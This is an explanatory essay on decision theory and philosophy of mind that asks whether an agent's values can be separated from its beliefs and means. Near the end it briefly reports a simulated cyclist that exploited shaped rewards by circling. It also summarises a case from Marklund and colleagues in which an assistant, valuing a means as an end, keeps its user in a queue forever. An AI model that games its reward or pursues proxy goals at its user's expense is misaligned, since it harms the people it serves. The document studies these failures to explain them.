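# Whether an agent's values can be separated from its beliefs and its means

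## What beliefs, values and means are in the standard theory of choice

Decision theory studies rational choice, especially by agents who are uncertain what their acts will lead to. An agent is a person or anything else that can deliberate and act. The standard theory describes an agent by its values and its beliefs about the world, and the means it picks follow from the two together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, though not everyone accepts this. Frank Ramsey sketched the theory in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey gave it its main mathematical forms between 1944 and 1965.

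Critics can accept that the split between beliefs and values is useful but doubt that it is fundamental. There may be no sharp boundary between means and ends, or a desire may be a special kind of belief. To judge these claims, we need to know what the split is, which is complicated because different versions of the theory draw the line between belief and value in different places.

### A decision about an umbrella

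An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes beliefs, values and means. A woman about to go on a long walk has to decide whether to take her umbrella. She dislikes carrying it, but she dislikes getting wet more. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. Her credence that it will rain is 0.6. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how much she values it. Three outcomes matter to her: getting wet (utility 0), staying dry but carrying an umbrella (5), and staying dry with her hands free (10).

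| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so she should take it. Her *preference* is her ranking of the options (or, in some versions of the theory, of propositions). If she is rational, she prefers taking the umbrella to leaving it.

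The utilities carry more information than the order of the outcomes. Suppose the three numbers were 2, 4 and 8. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 4.4, so she should leave it. Her choice changes because the middle outcome, which was halfway between the worst and the best, is now only a third of the way up. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility or adding seven to each changes no choice, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature.

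Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent cares about it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent cares about it because it leads to something else that it values. The terminal values are the numbers in the cells of the table, and the instrumental values in the last column are calculated from them and the agent's credences. If the forecast improves and her credence in rain drops to 0.4, the value of leaving the umbrella at home rises from 4 to 6, even though her feelings about rain and umbrellas have not changed. So in the standard theory, every instrumental value depends on both beliefs and values. It remains an open question whether the terminal values also depend on beliefs.

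Everyday preferences are often of this mixed kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to warm a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists who describe preferences as rankings of goods therefore face an ambiguity, which many philosophers avoid by treating preferences as rankings of states of the world.

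The umbrella example also shows why a single choice reveals so little about beliefs and values. A neighbour who sees the woman leave without her umbrella cannot tell whether she thinks rain unlikely (credence 0.4, utilities 0, 5 and 10) or thinks it likely but minds it less (credence 0.6, utilities 2, 4 and 8), because she would leave the umbrella at home in either case.

### From preferences to numbers

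To get further, the neighbour would need to know many more of her preferences, including preferences about gambles. A *representation theorem* proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain axioms, they can be described by a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The main theorems share two axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent swaps A for B and B for C, then pays to get A back, and so ends up with what it had at the start but less money. For a finite set of options, these two axioms are enough to assign numbers that match the agent's ranking. Further axioms are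 needed to fix the distances between the numbers or to derive probabilities, and these axioms differ between theorems.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) considered preferences over lotteries whose probabilities are stated. To completeness and transitivity they added continuity (if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (replacing one prize in a lottery with a better one, at the same probability, never makes the lottery worse). Lotteries can then be used to measure how far apart outcomes are in value. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. By the same test, the walker with utilities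 0, 5 and 10 would exchange a dry, encumbered walk for a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, while the walker with utilities 2, 4 and 8 would accept a 1/3 chance of the best. Beliefs can't be confused with values in this setting because the theorist supplies the probabilities and leaves out the agent's own beliefs. A mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold is not given the probabilities.

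Savage (1954) did without stated chances and distinguished states, outcomes and acts. *States* are features of the world that the agent does not control, and they are the objects of belief. *Outcomes* are the objects of desire. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. If someone strictly prefers winning a prize when a coin lands heads to winning the same prize when it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely, provided that the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Savage used such preferences to define "more likely", and proved that preferences meeting his axioms fix exactly one probability function, along with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. This separates belief from value as cleanly as preferences alone could allow, but it requires strong assumptions. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including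 an "act" that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Outcomes must also be worth the same in every state. Lemonade is better on hot days, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", but then some act must deliver lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the objection that one of Savage's axioms is plausible only if the agent regards the states as probabilistically independent of her acts, so the theorist has to know something about her beliefs before inferring them.

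Jeffrey (1965) dropped the three categories. In his theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and a single set of propositions carries both credence and *desirability*; an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of A, written V(A), is the expected utility of A on the supposition that A is true:

V(A) = Σᵢ V(A & Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ | A)

The Sᵢ are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in Sᵢ given A. Taking the umbrella still has a desirability of 5 and leaving it at home 4, so long as leaving it does not make rain more likely. The weather now has a desirability too. If the woman's credence that she will take the umbrella is 0.8 given rain and also 0.8 given no rain, then V(rain) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 and V(no rain) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. Savage's scheme assigns no desirability to the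 weather and no credence to her own actions.

Jeffrey read V(A) as news value, a measure of how glad or sorry the agent would be to learn that A is true. This can differ from the benefit of bringing A about. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the case of two self-interested twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily; if only one is nasty, the nasty twin gets 7 and the nice one 0. Either twin would be glad to learn that she will act nicely, because her sister will probably do the same, so V(nice) is well above V(nasty). Yet whatever her sister does, she gets more by being nasty. Broome grants that this may be a cogent objection to the theory as an account of decision, but argues that it does no harm to the theory as an account of how good things are, which is the role that matters for a question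 about values.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, assuming that every proposition divides into more specific ones. A swim with friends divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without, and the swim with cramp divides again according to whether the swimmer drowns. Every desirability is then an average that depends on credences, and Broome points out that no proposition can serve as a final outcome. Unlike Savage's axioms, Bolker's do not in general determine a single probability function.

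### Three questions that are easy to run together

Separating ends from means requires dividing an agent's values into the things it cares about for their own sake and the things it cares about for what they lead to. The table in Savage's theory makes this division, but it is hard to find one in Jeffrey's theory. Even if an agent's ends and means could not be separated, its beliefs might still be distinct from its values. Jeffrey's theory, for example, has one function for belief, P, and another for value, V, even though nothing in it is an ultimate outcome.

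Whether values can be distinguished from beliefs is a question about an agent's whole psychology. If we knew everything the agent would choose, would there be one correct account of what its credences and its utilities each contribute to those choices? If not, other evidence might settle which account is correct, the agent might have definite credences that its choices never reveal, or there might be no fact about which account is correct.

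Values reduce to beliefs if wanting something is just believing something, for instance that the thing would be good. A philosopher who accepts this reduction can still distinguish the desire for a dry walk from the belief that it will rain, since they would be beliefs about different things. Being unable to tell an agent's values from its beliefs does not support the reduction either. If we can offset a change in the agent's probabilities with a change in its utilities, leaving every choice the same, we can also offset a change in utilities with a change in probabilities. This gives no reason to call belief more basic than value.

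A successful reduction of desire to belief needs a rule that picks out, for every proposition A, the belief that constitutes the agent's desire for A, so that two agents with the same credences about everything could not differ in what they want. The rule has to yield degrees of desire as well as an order, because the walker with utilities 0, 5 and 10 and the walker with 2, 4 and 8 rank the outcomes alike but choose differently. It must identify the belief without mentioning the agent's wants, which rules out "the belief that I would choose A", since that is a belief about the agent's own preference. It has to account for the apparent difference in direction of fit, that beliefs are supposed to fit the world while desires are supposed to move the agent to change it. The match between desire and belief must also hold after the agent learns something, since new evidence changes both credences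 and desirabilities. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that within expected utility theory the match cannot hold, and several philosophers have disputed his argument or proposed versions of the thesis that his proof does not rule out.

The behaviourist tradition instead derives beliefs from preferences. Many economists have held that preference is the only attitude that behaviour reveals directly, and that claims about beliefs and desires should not go beyond what preferences can establish. On the "revealed preference" view, a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. Savage's definition of "more likely" fits this programme well. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, contrasts the orthodox view with what he calls the naive one, on which credences and utilities come first and determine what an agent ought to prefer. On the orthodox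 view, as he describes it, they are mathematical constructs out of preferences. An agent therefore cannot fail to prefer whatever has the higher expected utility by her own credences and utilities, because any that did not fit her preferences would not be hers. Easwaran builds a theory on the naive view, though he does not claim to have a sufficient argument against the orthodox one.

Defining belief by preference has awkward consequences. Someone who did not care which outcome came about would have no preferences between bets, and so would count as thinking nothing more likely than anything else, though she could surely still think rain more likely than snow. Savage's axioms exclude such a person, but that does not explain why she could not have opinions about the weather. Someone else might think heads more likely but irrationally fail to prefer the bet on heads. Most philosophers therefore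 treat a preference as a judgement distinct from the choices it explains.

The theorems show which descriptions of a person's preferences, credences and utilities fit one another, but not which of these attitudes, if any, is basic. To conclude from a theorem that a person really has certain credences and utilities, one needs the further premise that anyone who can be described as having them does have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this premise is controversial. The same preferences also fit a description on which the person's credences break the laws of probability and the person fails to maximise expected utility. The mathematics often runs in a circle, from preferences to probabilities, from probabilities and preferences to expected utilities, and from expected utilities back to preferences.

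## The case for keeping beliefs and values apart

Representation theorems do not settle whether a person really has beliefs and desires as two different kinds of state. The best-known argument that she does goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that a desire lacks "any representative quality". Unlike a belief, which is false if it copies the world badly, a desire does not copy anything. On the *Humean theory of motivation*, every intentional act requires a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, and a belief alone never moves anyone to act. The philosopher Björn Petersson compares beliefs to a map for reaching destinations that desires have already set.

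The theory makes it easy to say where someone has gone wrong. Michael Smith, its leading modern defender, borrows an example from Bernard Williams. A man who wants a gin and tonic drinks from a glass that in fact holds gin and petrol. His mistake lies in his belief about the glass. Once he learns the truth he will no longer want to drink from it, though he will want a gin and tonic as much as before. Other mistakes survive any correction of belief. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, imagines someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting before him is a Picasso, yet has no desire to buy it. His beliefs may all be true and his logic in order, so the fault must lie in how he forms desires. (The rule he breaks has exceptions. Smith wants money and believes that he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he is not irrational for having no desire to kill her.)

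### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list afterwards. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* says that he can correct it by altering what he wrote. Philosophers now say that the two lists differ in *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, should fit the world, whereas a desire, like the shopper's list, is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

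Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they behave. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist and dispose its holder to bring p about. For example, a woman who believes that her kitchen is tidy stops believing it when she sees dirty plates. If she wants the kitchen to be tidy, she still wants this after seeing the plates, and the desire disposes her to wash them.

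Smith argues from this that beliefs cannot be motives. Having a motive means having a goal, and someone who finds that the world does not match their goal has grounds for changing the world but not the goal. A mismatch between the world and a belief is instead grounds for changing the belief. The full Humean theory also requires the premise that desires are the only states the world should fit, which Smith calls plausible.

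Smith's conclusion allows a Humean to agree with Kantians that beliefs sometimes produce desires. When someone infers q from p and "if p then q", her premises explain why she believes q, but nobody would call them her motives for believing it. In the same way, the belief that a stranger needs help could rationally produce a desire to help him, and the desire would then be the motive. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replied that Smith had not identified the central issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it in Hume's favour.

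Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise a different difficulty by asking what the test means by a "perception that not-p". If perceiving that the road is wet already involves believing that it is wet, the test uses the notion of belief to explain belief. Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) refers instead to a perception "with the content that not p", which someone could have without believing it. But the test then misclassifies some beliefs and desires. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and nothing that happens to him will shake that belief. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, really wants the 49ers to win, but her desire will disappear as soon as they start losing.

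Decision theory can handle the driver and Jim. Evidence lowers a credence only if it is less likely when the proposition is true than when it is false. A hot, dry road produces shimmering patches, so seeing them need not lower the driver's credence that the road is dry. The standard rule for updating never changes a credence of 1, like Jim's, but it still counts as a credence because of its other roles, such as weighting the utilities of outcomes. This reply goes beyond direction of fit, and it is close to what Sobel and Copp allow. They reject direction of fit as a definition but accept that a broader account might distinguish beliefs from desires by their many different roles in inference and action. Sue's case is a problem only for the view that learning can never change a desire, and the Humean theory does not require that view.

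### What the separation is good for

The two walkers in the umbrella example have different utilities: 0, 5 and 10 for the first, and 2, 4 and 8 for the second. The first should take her umbrella if her credence in rain is above 1/2, and the second if hers is above 2/3. A forecaster who tells them both that the chance of rain is 0.6 can help both without knowing either threshold. If she could only give instructions, she would have to find out what each walker wanted, because "take an umbrella" would be good advice for the first and bad advice for the second.

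Keeping beliefs and values apart is also efficient within a single mind. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), gives the example of a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which can help its owner stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. Suppose a creature faces ten kinds of situation and has ten goals. If it stores a separate instruction for every pairing, it needs a hundred of them. If it stores situations and goals separately, it needs only twenty items, plus some way of combining them, and when it acquires a new goal it can draw at once on everything it already knows. New evidence is also easier to absorb, because the creature can revise its beliefs about the situation without changing its goals.

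These advantages bear on a question that the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) raised on the online forum LessWrong in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* He found it intuitively obvious that rational preferences divide into beliefs and values, but much less obvious why they should. He was partly responding to Vladimir Nesov's observation that two probability functions can represent any preferences that a probability function and a utility function can. Dai raised the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds, though he did not claim this was likely.

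In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai offered two tentative answers. The first is that the separation saves computation. An agent that stored its preferences as two probability functions would have to revise both whenever it learned something, whereas an agent with a probability function and a utility function has to revise only the first, which is half the work. The second is that it makes communication easier between people with a common prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same evidence. If one of them knows a lot about mushrooms, she can tell the other how likely a particular mushroom is to be poisonous, and if he trusts her he can adopt her figure. Without a common prior, she would have to give him all her evidence so that he could work out his own. Wei Dai suggested that evolution might therefore have favoured people who shared priors as far as possible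 and differed mainly in their utilities.

Both answers explain why the usual division would be convenient, but neither shows that an agent organised differently would be making a mistake. The second also works only if other people divide their preferences the same way.

Someone else in the discussion added that evolution would protect an organism's goals from revision, because an animal that argued itself out of wanting food or sex would leave few descendants. A critic replied with the example of a dog that is poked with a hot poker as soon as it barks, and barks less afterwards. We could say that the dog now believes barking leads to pain, or that it now values barking less, but the critic thought it simpler to say only that the connections in its brain that lead to barking have weakened. The defender replied that the dog's ultimate value, avoiding pain, had not changed, and that anyone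 whose account makes values change this often has drawn the line between values and beliefs in the wrong place.

The two accounts make different predictions about what the dog will do if it discovers that the poker is now cold. If it had been keeping quiet because it expected pain, it should start barking again straight away. If the poker had merely weakened its habit of barking, the discovery should make no immediate difference. So although the division between beliefs and values is useful, some animals may not have it, and others may have it for only some of what they do.

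Wei Dai also pointed out that the division depends on the independence axiom, which in his version says that what you prefer to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose you can have an apple or an orange for free, or pay a penny for a closed box that holds one or the other, depending on how a coin landed. If you maximise expected utility and care only about which fruit you get, you have no reason to pay. But someone who cares about the overall pattern, and wants an apple in the world where the coin landed heads and an orange in the world where it landed tails, would pay the penny. She does not value each world separately and then weight it by its probability, so Wei Dai concluded that we could not say she had a belief about which world was real. Her preferences are still orderly and guide her choices, so a Humean needs to claim more than that people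 have consistent preferences. Wei Dai thought that human preferences do satisfy independence, at least approximately, and was puzzled about why.

### Probability without preference

The physicist E. T. Jaynes kept beliefs and values apart more directly, by deriving the laws of probability before saying anything about what anyone wants. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he built on work by Richard Cox and asked how a reasoner should grade the plausibility of propositions. He required the grades to be real numbers that agree with common sense about what makes a proposition more or less plausible, and he required any two valid routes to the same conclusion to give it the same grade.

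Suppose that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is given B. We can build up "A and B and C" by starting with the first pair or with the last, and the two routes must agree. Given some assumptions about smoothness, this forces the product rule, once we choose a suitable scale for the grades:

P(A & B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

A similar argument about a proposition and its negation gives P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. The derivation does not rely on bets or preferences, so it applies even to someone who does not care how anything turns out. Such a person can still have opinions about the weather, which is a problem for anyone who defines belief by preference.

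This shows that probability has a meaning of its own, but not which probabilities a given person has. If we raise her probabilities for the things she likes and adjust her utilities to compensate, the new probabilities can also obey both rules. Jaynes also required that equivalent states of knowledge receive equal plausibilities. If nothing a gambler knows distinguishes the six faces of a die, each should get 1/6, and a function that gives more to the face she has bet on violates this requirement. But to infer her actual probabilities from this requirement, we would have to know her evidence and assume that she had responded to it correctly. Jaynes had no comparable derivation for utilities, which he thought less firmly grounded than prior probabilities.

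### States that seem to do both jobs

States that are both beliefs and desires would be a difficulty for the Humean theory, which treats the two as distinct. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for such a state in 1986, and moral conviction is the usual candidate. A woman convinced that she ought to visit her sick father seems both to hold something true and to be moved to go. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists besire theorists as one of the two main camps that dispute the Humean theory.

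A single state, a besire, could pass both parts of Smith's test, because its belief and its desire have different contents. The woman believes that visiting her father is right, and she desires to visit him. When she notices that she has stayed at home all week, what she notices conflicts with what she desires but not with what she believes. If the two contents were the same, the test would rule besires out, since no state can both disappear and persist when its holder perceives that not-p.

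A better argument for the Humean view is that someone can keep a belief about what she ought to do and lose the inclination to act on it. If the woman becomes depressed, she may still believe that she ought to visit her father but feel no inclination to do it, which would be hard to explain if the belief and the inclination were one state. A besire theorist can answer that depression has replaced her original conviction with a mere belief. But the theorist must then explain what the conviction and the mere belief have in common, and the obvious answer is that both include the belief that the visit is right.

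Animal signals are harder for the Humean. Millikan argues that some representations describe the world and direct behaviour at once, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. Millikan assumes, plausibly, that the chicks respond directly to the call, without inferring that they should go from a belief that food is there and a desire to eat. The honeybee's dance similarly indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. On her view, these representations are more primitive than beliefs or desires, rather than combinations of the two, because a creature can use pure beliefs and pure desires only once it can combine them by practical inference.

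The Humean can reply that one state may have two separable roles. Millikan herself gives the hen's call two contents, roughly "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". The description is false if there is no food, and even when it is true, the chicks may not follow the instruction. Direction of fit then distinguishes roles rather than whole states. This is compatible with decision theory, which uses credence and utility functions to describe an agent but doesn't require a separate item in the brain for each.

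It gives less support to the Humean theory of motivation, which says that a desire and a belief combine to produce each act. We can distinguish the two roles of the hen's call, but on Millikan's account the chicks cannot use one without the other. A chick that had just eaten could not note where the food was and come back later. The Humean must say either that the chicks are not acting intentionally or that the theory applies only to creatures capable of practical inference.

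*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) gives some support to the first option. Ward argues that a state which shapes behaviour represents a goal only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. When a motor neuron fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing does not represent a command to contract. By this standard, the call would not represent a goal for the chicks if it merely set off a fixed run towards the sound, but it might if they would find their way round a fence to get to the food. Ward does not rule out states that both describe and direct.

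Pushmi-pullyu states may also not be a special kind of representation. Theories like Millikan's explain what a representation means by its biological function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core claims of these theories imply that all representations are, including human beliefs and desires. Artiga takes this to undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the category, which was to distinguish primitive states from the more sophisticated ones that came later.

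Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu too, since they direct what we do and also describe our future so that we can plan around it. In practice, these two roles can be separated. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday packs a bag, and also turns down a dinner at home because she expects to be away. If the airline cancels the flight, she stops expecting to be in Lisbon, but she may want to be there just as much as before.

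## Whether means can be told from ends

The table in the umbrella example separates the woman's terminal values from her instrumental ones. Several philosophers and psychologists have doubted that people's values divide this way.

### Ends that change along with the means

John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that means and ends form a continuum. He used an example from Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners touch the hot meat, lick their fingers and like the taste. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey thought this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means of reaching it. For him, an end is something a person has in view while she acts, and she revises it as she learns what reaching it takes and what else it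 brings about. Once she reaches it, it becomes a means or an obstacle to whatever she does next.

Lamb's story can be explained without a continuum of means and ends. A decision theorist would say that "pork and no house" is a worse outcome than "no pork and a house". The family can like pork as much as before even after taking the loss of the house into account, so the story shows only that ends can conflict. Dewey's idea that pursuing an end can teach someone to value new things is harder to fit into standard decision theory. Suppose a student takes up law to please her parents and comes to enjoy the arguments. The theory has a rule for how evidence should change her credences, but none for how studying law should change her utilities.

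Psychologists call what happened to the student functional autonomy. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that an activity which begins as a means to some satisfaction can continue after the satisfaction has stopped depending on it. The motive's connection to its origin is then only historical. For example, a former sailor longs for the sea though he no longer earns his living there, and a craftsman takes care over his work even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it.

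Allport's theory depends on the distinction between means and ends that Dewey wanted to soften, because on his account something is a means at one time and an end later. The theory does show that a value's history is a poor guide to whether it is a means or an end now. The change doesn't always happen. Many people work for decades for the money and never come to love the job, while others love an activity the first time they try it. When the change does happen, the new end may be a poor substitute for the old one. *Value Capture* describes people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. Institutions favour whatever they can easily measure at scale, so these people end up with narrower values than they would have had otherwise.

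Christine Korsgaard raised a different problem in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). She argued that whether someone values a thing as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether the thing is good in itself or gets its goodness from something else. Someone might treasure a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but only because she can also cook with it. If she learns that it is useless for cooking, she may stop treasuring it, even though she had valued it as an end. So a value that disappears when a belief changes is not always instrumental.

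### Utility and expected utility as different types

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, defended a sharp distinction between the two by writing out a decision procedure in the form of a computer program. In his example, a man can give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. The procedure assigns utility to the outcomes (she lives or dies) and expected utility to the actions (giving her the drug or withholding it). Both are real numbers, but Yudkowsky treats them as different kinds of quantity, like wind speeds and temperatures, and compares them to data types that a programming language won't convert into each other.

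He uses this to answer a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. When someone objects that mothers have died to save their sons, the philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice most. The first claim is about the utilities of outcomes, and it implies that she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her own state of mind was the same. The reply is about the expected utility of an action. Whatever she chose would have the highest expected utility, so the reply doesn't support the first claim.

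Instrumental values do not appear in this program, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once a planner represents the events between an action and its outcome. If getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, someone who wants chocolate can first work out how to get into the car, without reconsidering the whole plan at every step. The instrumental value of getting into the car is a stored result that saves effort, but sometimes she has to discard it. For example, she wouldn't get into the car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel, or drive to the supermarket after hearing that an earthquake had destroyed all the chocolate there.

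The program can also handle Dewey's and Korsgaard's examples if outcomes are complete enough. Yudkowsky considers a case in which saving the sister causes a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her recovery followed by the end of the world is then a single outcome with very low utility, but this does not make her life a mere means. A usable enamelled pan and a useless one also belong to different outcomes. The pan's value depends on its being usable, but that condition is part of the utility function and does not concern what the pan will lead to.

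Distinguishing terminal from instrumental value also prevents double counting. According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, terminal value can usually be assessed at a single event, whereas an event's instrumental value depends on what happens afterward. If a trip to the supermarket is worth taking because of the chocolate, adding the value of the trip to the value of the chocolate counts the chocolate twice.

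Two difficulties remain for Yudkowsky's approach. His program begins with a list of final outcomes, which Jeffrey's theory does not have. Yudkowsky also doubts that human brains keep ends and means apart. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of moral belief, and it may take someone a moment to realise that she wants less crime only for the sake of something else. His program shows that an agent could have separate ends and means, but whether people do is a question about psychology.

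### Turning instrumental value into reward

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, gives the distinction a precise form. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action, moves to a new state s′ and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows the best policy. Later rewards count for less, because we multiply them by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, for each step of delay. Rewards correspond to terminal values, and the part of a state's value that comes from later rewards is instrumental.

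Suppose Rosa wants a coffee. She has to walk to a café and then buy one, and she gets a reward of 10 only when she buys it. The café has a value of 10, and home has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The episode ends once she has her coffee, so that state has a value of 0.

Programmers often add rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster, which can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

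Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and add the following term to the reward for each move:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it returns. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. Every policy's total from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless we assume more about how the agent's world works.

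We are free to choose the potential, so we can set Φ equal to V* itself. Rosa's rewards then change as follows.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Wait at home | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Buy the coffee | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait in the café | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

Maya has the new rewards, which turn what was instrumental value for Rosa into reward. She seems to have no interest in coffee and simply to dislike waiting, first at home and then in the café. Rosa has to look ahead to see why she should leave the house, whereas Maya can pick whichever step is least unpleasant now. Yet they behave in exactly the same way, and waiting has the same effect on both. One turn of waiting at home lowers Rosa's total from 9 to 8.1, and it lowers Maya's by the same 0.9.

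Now suppose the coffee machine breaks, so that paying at the counter ends the trip with nothing to drink. Rosa no longer has any reason to go out. What Maya does depends on exactly what her reward is, which made no difference before. If it is still Rosa's reward plus the added term, paying brings her 0 − 10 = −10, so the trip is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Staying at home for ever brings her −0.9 now, the equivalent of −0.81 on the next turn, and so on, which also adds up to −9. She therefore has no more reason to go than Rosa has. The theorem guarantees this because it holds for any potential, including one based on out-of-date values.

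The other possibility is that the numbers in the last column have become attached to the steps themselves. Maya gets 0 for walking to the café and 0 for paying, whether or not there is any coffee, and she still dislikes staying at home, so she will walk to the café and pay even when she gets no coffee. Like Allport's sailor, she now does for its own sake what was once a means to something else. While the machine worked, the two versions of Maya received the same reward for every step, so no one could have told them apart by their behavior.

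A bonus in the reward can also be indistinguishable from an expectation. Many learning programs store an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, and correct it as they gain experience. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the added term F with one that receives only the original reward but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both correct their estimates by the same amounts at every step. If they choose actions according to the differences between the estimates, as almost all such programs do, both have the same probability of taking any given action next. The first learner could be said to have an extra value and the second an optimistic belief, but an observer could not tell from their choices which is which. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts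 and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit the evidence equally well even when the evidence is unlimited.

Rewarding an agent for being in a valuable state, and not just for moving to one, can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which we can picture as ordinary life, a queue and a concert. On an ordinary day, a music lover has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into the queue. A day in the queue is worth −1 to her, the concert the next day is worth 20, and then she returns to ordinary life. If she goes to every concert she can, she gains 19 every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day. Suppose her assistant mistakenly thinks a day in the queue is worth 1 in itself. It then calculates that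 going to concerts yields about 0.21 a day and staying in the queue yields 1 a day. It will keep her in the queue forever, which is actually worth −1 a day to her, the worst possible result.

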